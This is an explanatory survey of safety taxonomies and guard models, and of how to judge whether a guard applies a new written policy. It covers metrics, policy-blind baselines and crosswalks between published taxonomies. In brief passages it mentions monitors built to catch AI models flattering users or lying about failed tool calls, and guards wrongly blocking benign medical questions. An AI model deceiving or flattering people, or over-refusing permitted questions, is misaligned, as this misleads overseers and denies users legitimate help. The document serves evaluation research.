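# Shared harm taxonomies and out-of-distribution safety evaluation

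## Safety taxonomies, guard models and tests on unseen policies

A safety taxonomy is a published list of kinds of harmful content or use, called hazard categories, with a definition for each. Examples include violent crimes and self-harm. AI developers sort example messages into such categories to train software that detects harmful messages, and benchmark builders sort other examples into categories to test that software. When the training and test categories are similar, a good test result is hard to interpret, even if the benchmark builders present their test's rules as new.

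For example, a user might ask a travel website's chatbot to write ten five-star reviews of a hotel the user has never visited. The website's rules have three categories: (1) threats, (2) harassment, and (3) fraud and deception, which is defined to include fake reviews. Before the chatbot answers, a second model receives the message and the rules and returns "unsafe, category 3". The website can then block the request, warn the user or pass the case to a person.

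Those rules are the website's policy, which defines in writing what content counts as a violation in a given setting. The second model is a guard model, which checks whether a prompt or response violates a policy. Researchers also call it a guardrail or a guardian model. A deployer can use an entire published taxonomy as its policy, remove some categories, or write rules that no taxonomy contains.

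The category number in a guard model's verdict depends on how the policy lists its categories. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about injecting drugs. Under a policy of twelve categories, the right answer is "unsafe, S5", because controlled substances are the fifth category. If two unrelated categories higher up the list are deleted and the rest renumbered, the right answer becomes S3. A model that had only learned to answer S5 to drug questions would then be wrong.

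### From fixed labels to a policy in the prompt

Early moderation software used hand-written filters. Later software used classifiers for fixed kinds of harm, such as toxicity and hate speech. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build such a classifier. They collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model on the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

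A policy-conditioned guard model receives the policy as text with each item and is designed to apply that policy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4, a widely used guard. The prompt begins with an instruction to check for unsafe content, followed by the categories between two tags, the conversation, and a request to judge only the final message. The first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The default list runs from S1, Violent Crimes, to S14, Code Interpreter Abuse, and largely follows the taxonomy of the industry consortium MLCommons. Developers can include just the category names or a full description of each category, and Meta says they can customise both.

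Other guards use different input and output formats. Google's ShieldGemma checks one category at a time and answers yes or no, so testing a message against a twelve-category policy takes twelve runs, and the message counts as unsafe if any answer is yes. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mistral AI guard that takes a plain question ("Does this content promote violence?") and compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The prompt in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combines a built-in category list with an optional "dynamic policy" slot, where users can adjust the criteria for those categories.

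A guard model that accepts a policy in its prompt does not necessarily apply that policy, and researchers disagree about which guards count as adaptable. Meta describes the Llama Guard categories as customisable, but Calvi and colleagues list Llama Guard 4 as non-adaptive and ShieldGemma as adaptive. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that Llama Guard's users can exempt a category but must retrain the model to change the structure of the category list.

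This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-conditioned guard, which is also slower and more expensive to run. *BARRED* (2026) similarly criticizes guards that accept any policy for being less accurate than a model trained for the one task and for needing to be much larger. The size gap, at least, is closing. In October 2026 the nonprofit ROOST added PolicyLM, a guard with 1.7 billion parameters, to its collection. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), it can score a message against several categories of a user's own policy in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

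### Why a bank, a school and a hospital want different rules

Deployers' rules differ from one another, and often from anything in a general taxonomy. Finance has some of the most detailed rules. In the United States, a broker's communications with clients must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for evaluating an investment. A message can be polite and accurate in every sentence and still break that rule by leaving out the risks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a taxonomy for investment firms and their technology suppliers. They tested existing open guard models on it and found that the models missed most of the risks. They add that banks may need their own categories.

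Under the Department for Education's product safety standards for schools in England, *Generative AI* (updated in January 2026), a product for learners should not give final answers or full solutions by default. It should start with hints and show the full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. A correct worked answer to an algebra problem can therefore be a violation in a classroom, and none of Meta's fourteen categories covers it.

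In a hospital, a safety policy may allow some medical advice and prohibit other advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent talks to the patient and a guardrail agent screens every reply for individualised medical advice, rewriting the reply up to three times if it finds any. The guardrail agent's prompt contains a detailed definition of such advice and many examples. According to the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), general criteria are a poor substitute because medical risk often depends on specialised knowledge and the particular patient's context.

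Some rules concern the business more than harm to the public. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. No general taxonomy has a category for refunds. The paper also describes a medical service that wants to block sexual content but allow discussion of anatomy, which requires an exception to a familiar category rather than a new one. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of text that may be fine on a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that identical actions by AI agents can also deserve different verdicts under different policies.

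Piao and colleagues measured this dependence by having people label one set of images under five policies, ranging from very permissive to very strict. The share of images labelled unsafe was 0% under the most permissive policy and 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

### How to count a guard's mistakes

Developers train a guard on a training set, a collection of items with the right answers attached, and measure it on a test set of items kept out of training. Liu and colleagues' cleaned version of Aegis 2.0, a common dataset, has 24,096 training items and 1,964 test items. Both sets come from the same sources and follow the same taxonomy, so the test measures how the guard does on items similar to those it was trained on. A test is out-of-distribution when its items differ systematically from the training items, for instance in topic, language or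 style. An unseen-policy test evaluates a guard on a policy that was not used in training, and is meant to be out-of-distribution in its rules.

Suppose a test set holds 100 messages, of which 20 violate the policy, and a guard gives these answers:

| | Guard answers "unsafe" | Guard answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Complies with the policy | 10 | 70 | 80 |
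| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 85%. But a guard that answered "safe" to everything would get 80%, so researchers usually prefer two other measures. Precision is the share of the guard's "unsafe" verdicts that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the actual violations that the guard catches: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines them in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

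F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Without the 80 harmless messages, the guard still catches 15 of the 20 unsafe ones, so its recall stays at 0.75. Its precision rises to 1 because there are no harmless messages left to flag by mistake, and the same is true of any guard that flags at least one item. F1 rises to 0.86 even though the guard hasn't changed, and it now depends only on recall. A test set of only unsafe items can therefore measure only recall, and a guard that flags every message gets a perfect score.

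Two well-known test sets contain only harmful prompts: the 1,204 sample prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, and Do-Not-Answer, which has 939 instructions that a model should refuse. Liu and colleagues therefore report only recall on these sets for safe/unsafe classification, which can be misleading. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model, reached a recall of 0.99 on AILuminate and 0.95 on Do-Not-Answer, better than any of the specialised guards in the comparison. On a finance test that also contains harmless messages, its recall was 0.98 but its precision was only 0.38. More than six in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless, so its high recall comes from flagging nearly everything.

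Tests that use only harmful queries can also miss differences between real guards. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three guards on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 benign clinical questions. All three caught between 97.5% and 98.6% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard 3 (the 1B version) wrongly blocked 7.4% of the benign questions and IBM's Granite Guardian blocked 3.8%. Even at a rate of 7.4%, most blocks can be mistakes when harmful queries are rare. If 100 of 10,000 queries were harmful, the Llama guard would catch about 99 of them and wrongly block about 730 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about seven in eight of its blocks would be mistakes.

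### What a good score shows

Suppose that developers trained the travel website's guard on a taxonomy with a fraud category whose examples included fake reviews. A tester writes a new policy with a rule against "deceptive commercial conduct" and submits the request for hotel reviews. The guard answers "unsafe". It may have applied the new rule, or it may have recognised a kind of message that it learned to flag in training and would have given the same answer without the policy text. The tester can't tell which from this verdict, or from a thousand others like it. If the old and new rules agree on 90 of 100 test messages, a guard that applies the old rules perfectly and ignores the new ones gets 90 right.

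If the categories in a "new" policy match those a guard model learned in training, a good score shows that the guard can handle that content. That may be enough for a deployer whose own rules resemble the training policy. It is doubtful, though, that success on this policy predicts success on the next, and developers invite their users to make that inference. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its guard generalise to newly written policies, and Meta presented the first Llama Guard as adaptable to new taxonomies.

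*UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of written policies, to a small guard model's training data. The guard's score on the test half rose from 64.78 to 70.26, which the researchers had expected because the policies in both halves belong to the same safety domain. The guard improved only slightly on DynaBench, which also supplies a policy with every item, so the extra training may not have taught it much about using written policies in general.

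To test how well Shieldstral adapts, Calvi and colleagues designed a taxonomy separately from the one behind their synthetic training data, with different names, groupings and levels of detail. Ten of the twelve broadest test categories have a loose counterpart in training, but none of the narrowest matches one to one. Calvi and colleagues conclude that the guard's score reflects generalisation rather than memorisation. The different names rule out memorisation of the labels, but the guard could still have learned from its training data what, say, weapons content looks like and recognised it under another heading. Many of the test's wrong answers are themselves harmful, such as a text about kidnapping paired with a question about physical violence. This is a stronger safeguard because a guard that only detects harm in general would do badly, though one that had learned both kinds of harm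 in training could still do well.

How much this matters depends on how the score will be used. The ROOST guide that Ponak and colleagues introduce, written for people who choose guards for online platforms, puts a model's accuracy on the platform's own policy first. Few buyers have a large labelled test set for their own policy, so they may be tempted to rely on a published result on an unseen policy instead. If that result came from familiar categories, they can easily miss the guard's errors on their own policy. A school might install a high-scoring guard, see it stop threats and obscenities, and believe it enforces the whole policy while complete homework answers go through unflagged. A hospital that allows frank questions about anatomy might find the guard blocking them under a rule the hospital never wrote.

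## What makes a test policy new

How new a test policy is for a guard model depends on the labels the policy produces as well as on its text. Two policies with no sentences in common can label every message the same way, and changing one word of a policy can change the labels of thousands of messages.

Let R(x) and N(x) be the labels, safe or unsafe, that the reference policy and the new policy give to an item x. A policy-conditioned guard is a function of two inputs, the policy text and the item. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) likewise defines a safety judge as a function from a policy and a record of an AI agent's actions to a verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, add a second output, the list of rules that the item violates.

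Both definitions assume that the policy text determines every label, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote policies to train a small guard model. They had one AI model reword each policy without changing its meaning, had a second model label the same messages under both versions, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. Even then, a few labels depended on the wording.

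### Five kinds of novelty

A new policy for the travel website from the previous section could be new in any of these ways:

| Kind of novelty | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Requests for fake restaurant reviews, when the training data had only hotels | The messages; the rule stays the same |
| New wording | "Deceptive commercial conduct" replaces "fraud and deception" | The policy text; no label changes |
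| New category | A ban on recommending rival booking sites | Some messages go from safe to unsafe |
| Moved boundary or added exception | Invented reviews become acceptable if marked as samples | Labels near an existing rule, in either direction |
| New form of rule | Only the person who made a booking may ask about it | The label depends on facts outside the message |

An ordinary test set has new items but not a new policy. Piao and colleagues point out that Llama Guard's developers trained and evaluated it within one taxonomy, so its scores measure how it handles new messages under the rules it was trained on. Rewording the policy tests whether the guard depends on particular phrases, but the guard can still pass by applying the old rule because no label has changed.

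A new category can be new in name only. If an old rule already covered every message in the category, adding it changes the category code in some verdicts but doesn't change any safe/unsafe labels.

Category boundaries can move even when the list of categories stays the same. Chakrabarti and colleagues started from a moderate policy for each kind of harm and wrote four stricter or more permissive versions. For some harms they also made small variants, for instance by deleting one protected group from a hate-speech policy.

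The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, illustrates how much a boundary can matter. The guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the prompts in the first Aegis dataset, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set the order reverses, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The model is identical in both modes, so the reversal comes from where each dataset's builders set the boundary between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team's average score uses the better mode for each dataset, which a deployer can't identify without labelled data.

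Moving a policy's boundary can also leave nearly all labels unchanged. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. They started with 11 short label definitions and added up to 166 rules, including exceptions. The most detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same, because most posts are not close to a boundary.

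Rules of a new form are harder to express in the notation. The English school standards, for example, allow a full solution only after a genuine attempt, so the same message can get either label depending on what came before it, and no function of the message alone can always be right. The policies in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), written for the technology company Cisco, require a guard to judge whole conversations and to label harmful intent and harmful content separately. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses, while a user who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may get harmful content without any bad intent.

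Some rules require a judgement about whether a claim is true or what its author intended. A guard trained to give each text a single label may never have been given such a rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately excluded these rules, so even high scores on new policies are no evidence of how well their guard would apply them.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe a dataset by the probability of each combination of input x and label y, which they split into two factors:

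p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is how common each input is, and the second is how likely each label is for a given input. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The label "cat" still applies to a cartoon cat, just as the label "fake review" still applies when the request is for a fake restaurant review.

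Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right labels change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language research, calls this "label shift". Its example is the sentence "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. New categories and moved boundaries are concept shifts. If the inputs change as well, the review calls it a full shift.

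Concept shift is the harder of the two. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no learning method can withstand arbitrary changes in how labels relate to inputs, because those changes come from outside the training procedure. A classifier that never receives the policy cannot detect that the website now allows sample reviews.

A policy-conditioned guard can detect a change of policy because the policy is in its prompt. The review describes the general technique of adding an indicator of the task or domain to the input, which can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. The guard's input is the pair of policy and message, and the right label for a given pair never changes. A new policy is an unfamiliar value of one part of the input, so a guard could, in principle, handle policies that were not in its training data. If the guard's output doesn't depend on the policy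 text, however, the original concept shift remains and the guard can't detect it.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that a classifier's error on new data is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the old data, a measure of how far the inputs have changed, and the distance between the old and new labelling functions. If both policies label the same items, the second term is zero and the third is the share of items they label differently.

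Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the distance between labelling functions is undefined for inputs that never occur in the old data, because the old data is compatible with any label for them. If a training set has no homework questions, for example, we can't tell from it how its annotators would have labelled a worked solution. Chen and Xia solve the problem mathematically by comparing each new input with nearby old ones. A tester who has the written reference policy can more simply label the test items under both policies.

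### The policy-blind baseline

Consider a classifier that applies the reference policy perfectly and never reads the new one. It is right about an item exactly when the two policies agree on that item. Let d be the share of test items on which they disagree, that is, on which R(x) and N(x) differ. Then:

accuracy = 1 − d

The classifier flags exactly the items that violate the old policy. When it is scored against the new policy, its recall is the share of the new policy's violations that also violate the old one, and its precision is the share of the old policy's violations that also violate the new one. These scores are the policy-blind baseline. The items that the two policies label differently form the disagreement set, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

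The numbers in the following illustration are invented. A tester labels 1,000 items under both policies:

| | Unsafe under the reference policy | Safe under the reference policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under the new policy | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Safe under the new policy | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

The disagreement set has 50 + 25 = 75 items, so d is 0.075. The policy-blind classifier gets all 75 wrong, and these are the only items where the new policy makes a difference. Its overall accuracy is still 92.5%, with 90% recall (450 of 500), 94.7% precision (450 of 475), and an F1 of 92.3%. Most readers would take these for good results on an unseen policy.

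Now suppose another guard reads the new policy and is right 95% of the time on every kind of item. Its overall accuracy is only 2.5 points higher than the policy-blind classifier's. It gets about 71 of the 75 disagreement items right, but it also makes about 46 mistakes on the 925 items where the policies agree, while the policy-blind classifier makes none on those items. With 100 test items instead of 1,000, chance alone would typically move the guard's accuracy by about two points, enough to hide most of the difference.

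More generally, if a guard's accuracy is a where the policies agree and b where they disagree, its total is:

accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × b

When d is 0.075, raising b from 0 to 1 adds only 7.5 points to the total score. A guard that scores 98% on the familiar items and 20% on the disagreement set has a total of about 92%, and so does a guard that scores 92% on both. Telling the two guards apart requires separate scores for each group of items.

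The value of d depends on the test items as well as the two policies. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts violated the platform's rules, or 27 in every 1,000. If one in ten of those violations were new and no other label changed, the disagreement set would contain about three posts per 1,000, and the policy-blind accuracy would be 99.7%. Random traffic is therefore a poor test of whether a guard uses its policy.

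Testers can instead look for items on which policies disagree. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) presents images that one policy allows and another blocks, to check whether a guard follows the policy or "a generic safe/unsafe prior". If each image appears once under each policy, a guard that ignores the policy gets exactly half of the answers right.

CoPE's results show how a high baseline can weaken a test. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE scored an F1 of 84% on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, and take this to suggest that it generalises well to unseen policy specifications. On the same data, Llama Guard 3 scored 83% and ShieldGemma 82%, and they class both as fixed-taxonomy models. If guards with a fixed definition of hate speech score within two points of CoPE, the Ethos result is weak evidence that CoPE applied a new definition. The gap was much wider on the paper's internal hate-speech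 test, where the same two guards trailed CoPE by 17 and 11 points.

The baseline only approximates a policy-blind guard's score, because real guards don't apply their reference policy perfectly. If such a guard departs from its reference policy on a share e of the items, its accuracy lies between 1 − d − e and 1 − d + e. It can beat the baseline if its departures happen to be right under the new policy.

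### What overlap implies about the model

A high baseline is a property of the test and doesn't show that the guard ignored the policy. Researchers found the same in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did far better than chance on popular datasets, which had led many researchers to infer that models trained on those datasets weren't really reasoning from the premise.

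Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested that inference. On one dataset, a model with partial input reached 70% accuracy, against 91% with the full input. They then took 600 examples from this task and a related one, all of which a simple baseline had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. The full-input models were right in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the eighth. So the models mostly used the context, though the training data would often have let them do without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models did rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

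Guards may also vary in how much they rely on the written policy. Some developers train theirs on examples that a guard can't consistently label correctly without using the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues label the same text differently under contradictory policies, and *Shieldstral* pairs one text with a category it violates and with a similar category it doesn't. A guard trained like this might apply a new policy very well and still get a score that a policy-blind classifier could match, if the test has few disagreement items. But training on written policies doesn't guarantee that a guard will follow them, since Li and colleagues found that one such guard often kept its "unsafe" verdict after they removed the violated rule.

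Testers can also overestimate the overlap between policies. Berlin and Swanda had one AI model label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, under several definitions of the same category, including those of four published taxonomies. For non-violent crime, the definitions disagreed on between 20.9% and 58.7% of conversations. A classifier that applied one definition under a policy that used another would be right only 41% to 79% of the time. A tester who matched the two policies by category name would miss this difference and wrongly conclude that the new policy contained nothing new.

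For hate speech, the disagreement was only 3 to 20 per 1,000. But HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so some of that agreement probably comes from conversations that no definition would count as hate speech.

A crosswalk, which matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, should therefore compare definitions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) maps a dataset's category to a common list only if the dataset's own definition fits, and calls the result "a documented judgment, not a measurement". Labelling the test items under both policies also involves judgement, but it yields d directly.

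### New relative to what?

Developers train a guard model in stages, and a policy may be absent from one stage but present in another. The Qwen Team, for example, started with Qwen3 models already trained on general text and then on instructions, and trained them further on more than 1.19 million safety examples, many of them labeled with help from other Qwen models. Calling a policy "unseen" usually means only that it was absent from the last stage. The well-known taxonomies are public, so the general text used for pretraining very probably includes them and papers that discuss them.

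Even within the last stage, an "unseen" policy can closely resemble one used in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on randomly chosen policy variations held out of training. Each is a new text, but the training data included other variations of the same original policy, some stricter and some more permissive. The relevant reference policy is then the training variation that agrees most with the test policy, and d may be small.

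On a strict view, nobody can call a policy new to a model if the model's pretraining data is secret. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without checking that the test data differs from the training data. Some of the researchers had no access to the training data, while others had it but published no extensive analysis.

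Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, defend a looser standard. They concede that the misbehaviour in their test sets, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls, is not new relative to pretraining, but argue that guards learn in later training which behaviour counts as benign or malign. They cite their finding that guards trained without examples of these failures often missed them. That is good evidence that reading about a harm in pretraining isn't enough to make a guard flag it. It doesn't show that pretraining has no effect, and the effect could be larger for a policy-conditioned guard, because a familiar category name in the prompt may lead the guard to use a definition from its pretraining text.

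Berlin and Swanda's work suggests this matters most when a definition is short, because, they argue, each model then fills the gaps from its training. Given one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations. With much longer documents with rules for borderline cases (the one for harassment has over 300 lines), the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the most capable models.

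Exposure in pretraining is a bigger problem for a one-line rule with a familiar name than for a detailed rule that departs from the public definition. Where the two definitions give different answers, a guard that relies on the public one will choose the wrong label. A tester can therefore calculate d twice, once against the policy from the guard's safety training and once against the closest public taxonomy. Correct labels on items where the new policy disagrees with both are the best evidence that the guard used the policy text it was given.

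## How similar the published taxonomies are

Most published taxonomies cover the same broad harms, such as violence, hate and self-harm, but they agree much less on what each category includes. Estimates of their overlap are also much higher when researchers match categories loosely than when they match them strictly.

### Seven hazards in seventeen taxonomies

In April 2024, MLCommons released v0.5, a trial version of the benchmark that became AILuminate. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark's taxonomy of 13 hazard categories. Version 0.5 has test prompts for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives), suicide and self-harm, and hate. Vidgen and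 colleagues read the documentation of 17 other taxonomies and listed the categories in each that corresponded to these seven.

According to their text, four taxonomies cover all seven hazards, seven miss one, two miss two, and one each misses three, four and five. Those counts add up to only 16. Their table shows five taxonomies with full coverage, which accounts for the seventeenth:

| Hazards without a match | Taxonomies |
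|---|---|
| 0 | Llama Guard (first version), ActiveFence, HarmBench, a combined list of company usage policies, Trustworthy LLMs |
| 1 | BeaverTails, SafetyBench, Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation, Detoxify, Salesforce's safety model, Jigsaw's Perspective API, Google's PaLM 2 filters |
| 2 | SimpleSafetyTests, Hive |
| 3 | OpenAI's moderation API |
| 4 | Microsoft's Azure AI content safety |
| 5 | Writer's toxicity check |

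Of the 119 taxonomy-hazard pairs, 96 (81%) have a match. All 17 taxonomies have some counterpart to violent crimes, and 16 have one to hate. Sex-related crimes and indiscriminate weapons each have a counterpart in only 11.

However, the 81% is closer to an upper limit on the overlap than a measurement of it, because the matching was generous. Vidgen and colleagues count the "toxicity" score from Detoxify, a filter for toxic comments, as covering child sexual exploitation, suicide and non-violent crimes, but a polite request for help with fraud may contain no toxic language. SafetyBench's single category "Illegal Activities" fills five of the seven columns. The researchers acknowledge that such broad categories make test results hard to interpret, and that some matches are imperfect, such as HarmBench's "General Harm" for suicide and self-harm.

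### From v0.5 to AILuminate and Llama Guard

MLCommons's taxonomy and Meta's guard models have influenced each other from the start. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons used Llama Guard, adapted to its own taxonomy, to judge chatbots' responses in the v0.5 trial. Llama Guard had a different category list at the time, but Meta later adopted MLCommons's. The fourteen categories of Llama Guard 4 are the thirteen from v0.5 plus Code Interpreter Abuse.

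MLCommons revised the list for version 1.0 of its benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve categories in three groups. Five are physical hazards, such as violent crimes and suicide. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", so a deployer may switch them off where they don't apply.

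The seven hazards from the trial keep their names, but some of their contents have changed. Violent crimes now include cruelty to animals. Prostitution and indecent exposure, listed under sex-related crimes in 2024, are no longer among the examples.

The rules about elections changed more. Version 0.5 had a separate category for factually incorrect information about how to vote. AILuminate puts elections under specialised advice, where a response violates the policy if it gives advice without a disclaimer, and annotators ignore whether the advice is true. If a user asks when the polls close, a chatbot that gives the correct time without a disclaimer violates only AILuminate's definition, while one that gives the wrong time but recommends checking it with the election office violates only v0.5's. Both answers are therefore in the disagreement set of the two taxonomies, which the same organisation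 published within about a year of each other. Llama Guard 4 still has the separate elections category, so a tester can't assume that it and AILuminate would label these answers the same way.

Definitions also change when other researchers adopt the list. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built *SalamahBench*, an Arabic benchmark based on the twelve AILuminate categories, with 8,270 harmful prompts that each appear in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. In their one-sentence definitions for annotators, the weapons category omits high-yield explosives, and the specialised advice category mentions medicine, law and finance but omits elections. They say that several leading laboratories now use the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, but that many organisations keep their own definitions.

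The training dataset Aegis 2.0 seems to take its categories from a different line of taxonomies. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions its categories "Criminal Planning", "Guns/Illegal Weapons" and controlled substances. The first Llama Guard had nearly the same three, whereas MLCommons divides this content between violent and non-violent crimes. A guard trained on Aegis 2.0 has therefore probably seen much of the content that AILuminate tests, but under different categories.

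### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

AILuminate's English version has 24,000 test prompts, half in a practice set for developers and half in an official set for grading. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per category in each. Some prompts are written as if by naive users who ask outright for harmful help. Others are written as if by users who know a little about safety measures and offer an excuse, such as being AI-safety researchers.

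Ghosh and colleagues say that 10% of the practice set is public and that developers can get the rest on request, but MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public on its website. The public 10% would be about as large as the sample of 1,204 prompts that Liu and colleagues used to test guards. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers can't train on it. It also keeps more prompts in reserve to rotate in and check for overfitting.

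The official prompts are secret, but the twelve definitions behind them are public, and a developer with the practice set has a random sample from the same pool of prompts. A good result on the official set therefore shows that a system handles new prompts under a familiar policy, which is what MLCommons designed it to show.

MLCommons foresaw that companies might exploit the categories, so its rules for v0.5 forbid them from analysing the topics within each category and tuning a chatbot to refuse those topics. It also conceals which models make up AILuminate's automatic evaluator, because a company could otherwise use the evaluator as a guard and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product. The candidates for that evaluator included Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma, which were trained on similar lists of harms. These precautions do not prevent a guard developer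 from training on the published taxonomy in good faith.

Other evaluators also hide their test items to keep them out of training data. The security company Gray Swan, for example, publishes the nine risk areas and the results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but not the items.

### A crosswalk of eight taxonomies

The following table applies a stricter rule to the seven v0.5 hazards. "Exact" means the taxonomy has a category whose name covers the hazard and little else. "Partial" means the closest category is broader, narrower or only related. "None" means there is no counterpart. In the last six rows, the matches come from Vidgen and colleagues and describe the taxonomies as of early 2024, and only the grading into exact and partial is new. One cell differs from theirs because they found no OpenAI category for child sexual exploitation, but OpenAI's moderation API has a subcategory for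 sexual content involving minors.

| Taxonomy | Violent crimes | Non-violent crimes | Sex-related crimes | Child sexual exploitation | Indiscriminate weapons | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Llama Guard 4 | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Llama Guard (2023) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | exact | partial |
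| BeaverTails | partial | partial | none | partial | partial | exact | partial |
| HarmBench | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| SimpleSafetyTests | partial | partial | none | partial | partial | exact | none |
| OpenAI moderation | partial | none | none | partial | partial | exact | exact |
| Azure AI content safety | partial | none | none | none | none | exact | partial |

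The two taxonomies in the MLCommons line match throughout. In the other six rows, only 6 of the 42 cells are exact matches, 27 are partial matches and 9 have no counterpart. Five of the six exact matches are for self-harm, the one hazard that nearly all of these taxonomies treat as a separate category.

HarmBench's measured coverage depends heavily on the matching rule. It counts as fully covering the seven hazards in the 2024 comparison but has no exact match here. Its nearest category to hate is "Harassment & Bullying", its weapons category combines chemical and biological weapons with drugs, and its "Illegal Activities" category corresponds to three separate hazards.

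The five remaining AILuminate categories have even fewer counterparts in these six taxonomies. Sexual content appears in four of them. Only BeaverTails has a category for privacy, only HarmBench has one for copyright, and none has one for defamation.

An exact match between category names doesn't guarantee the same labels, as Berlin and Swanda's comparison of definitions showed. Categories that match only partially can still agree on every item in a particular test. If a tester asks only about murder, for example, "violent crimes" and "illegal activities" give the same safe/unsafe labels. The crosswalk can therefore show where two policies might differ, but not how often they do.

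### What companies forbid

AI developers also publish usage policies, which are contracts that set out what users may not do, and they use these policies in training as well. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered GPT-4's training data to remove some content that violated its usage policies and trained the model to refuse certain requests.

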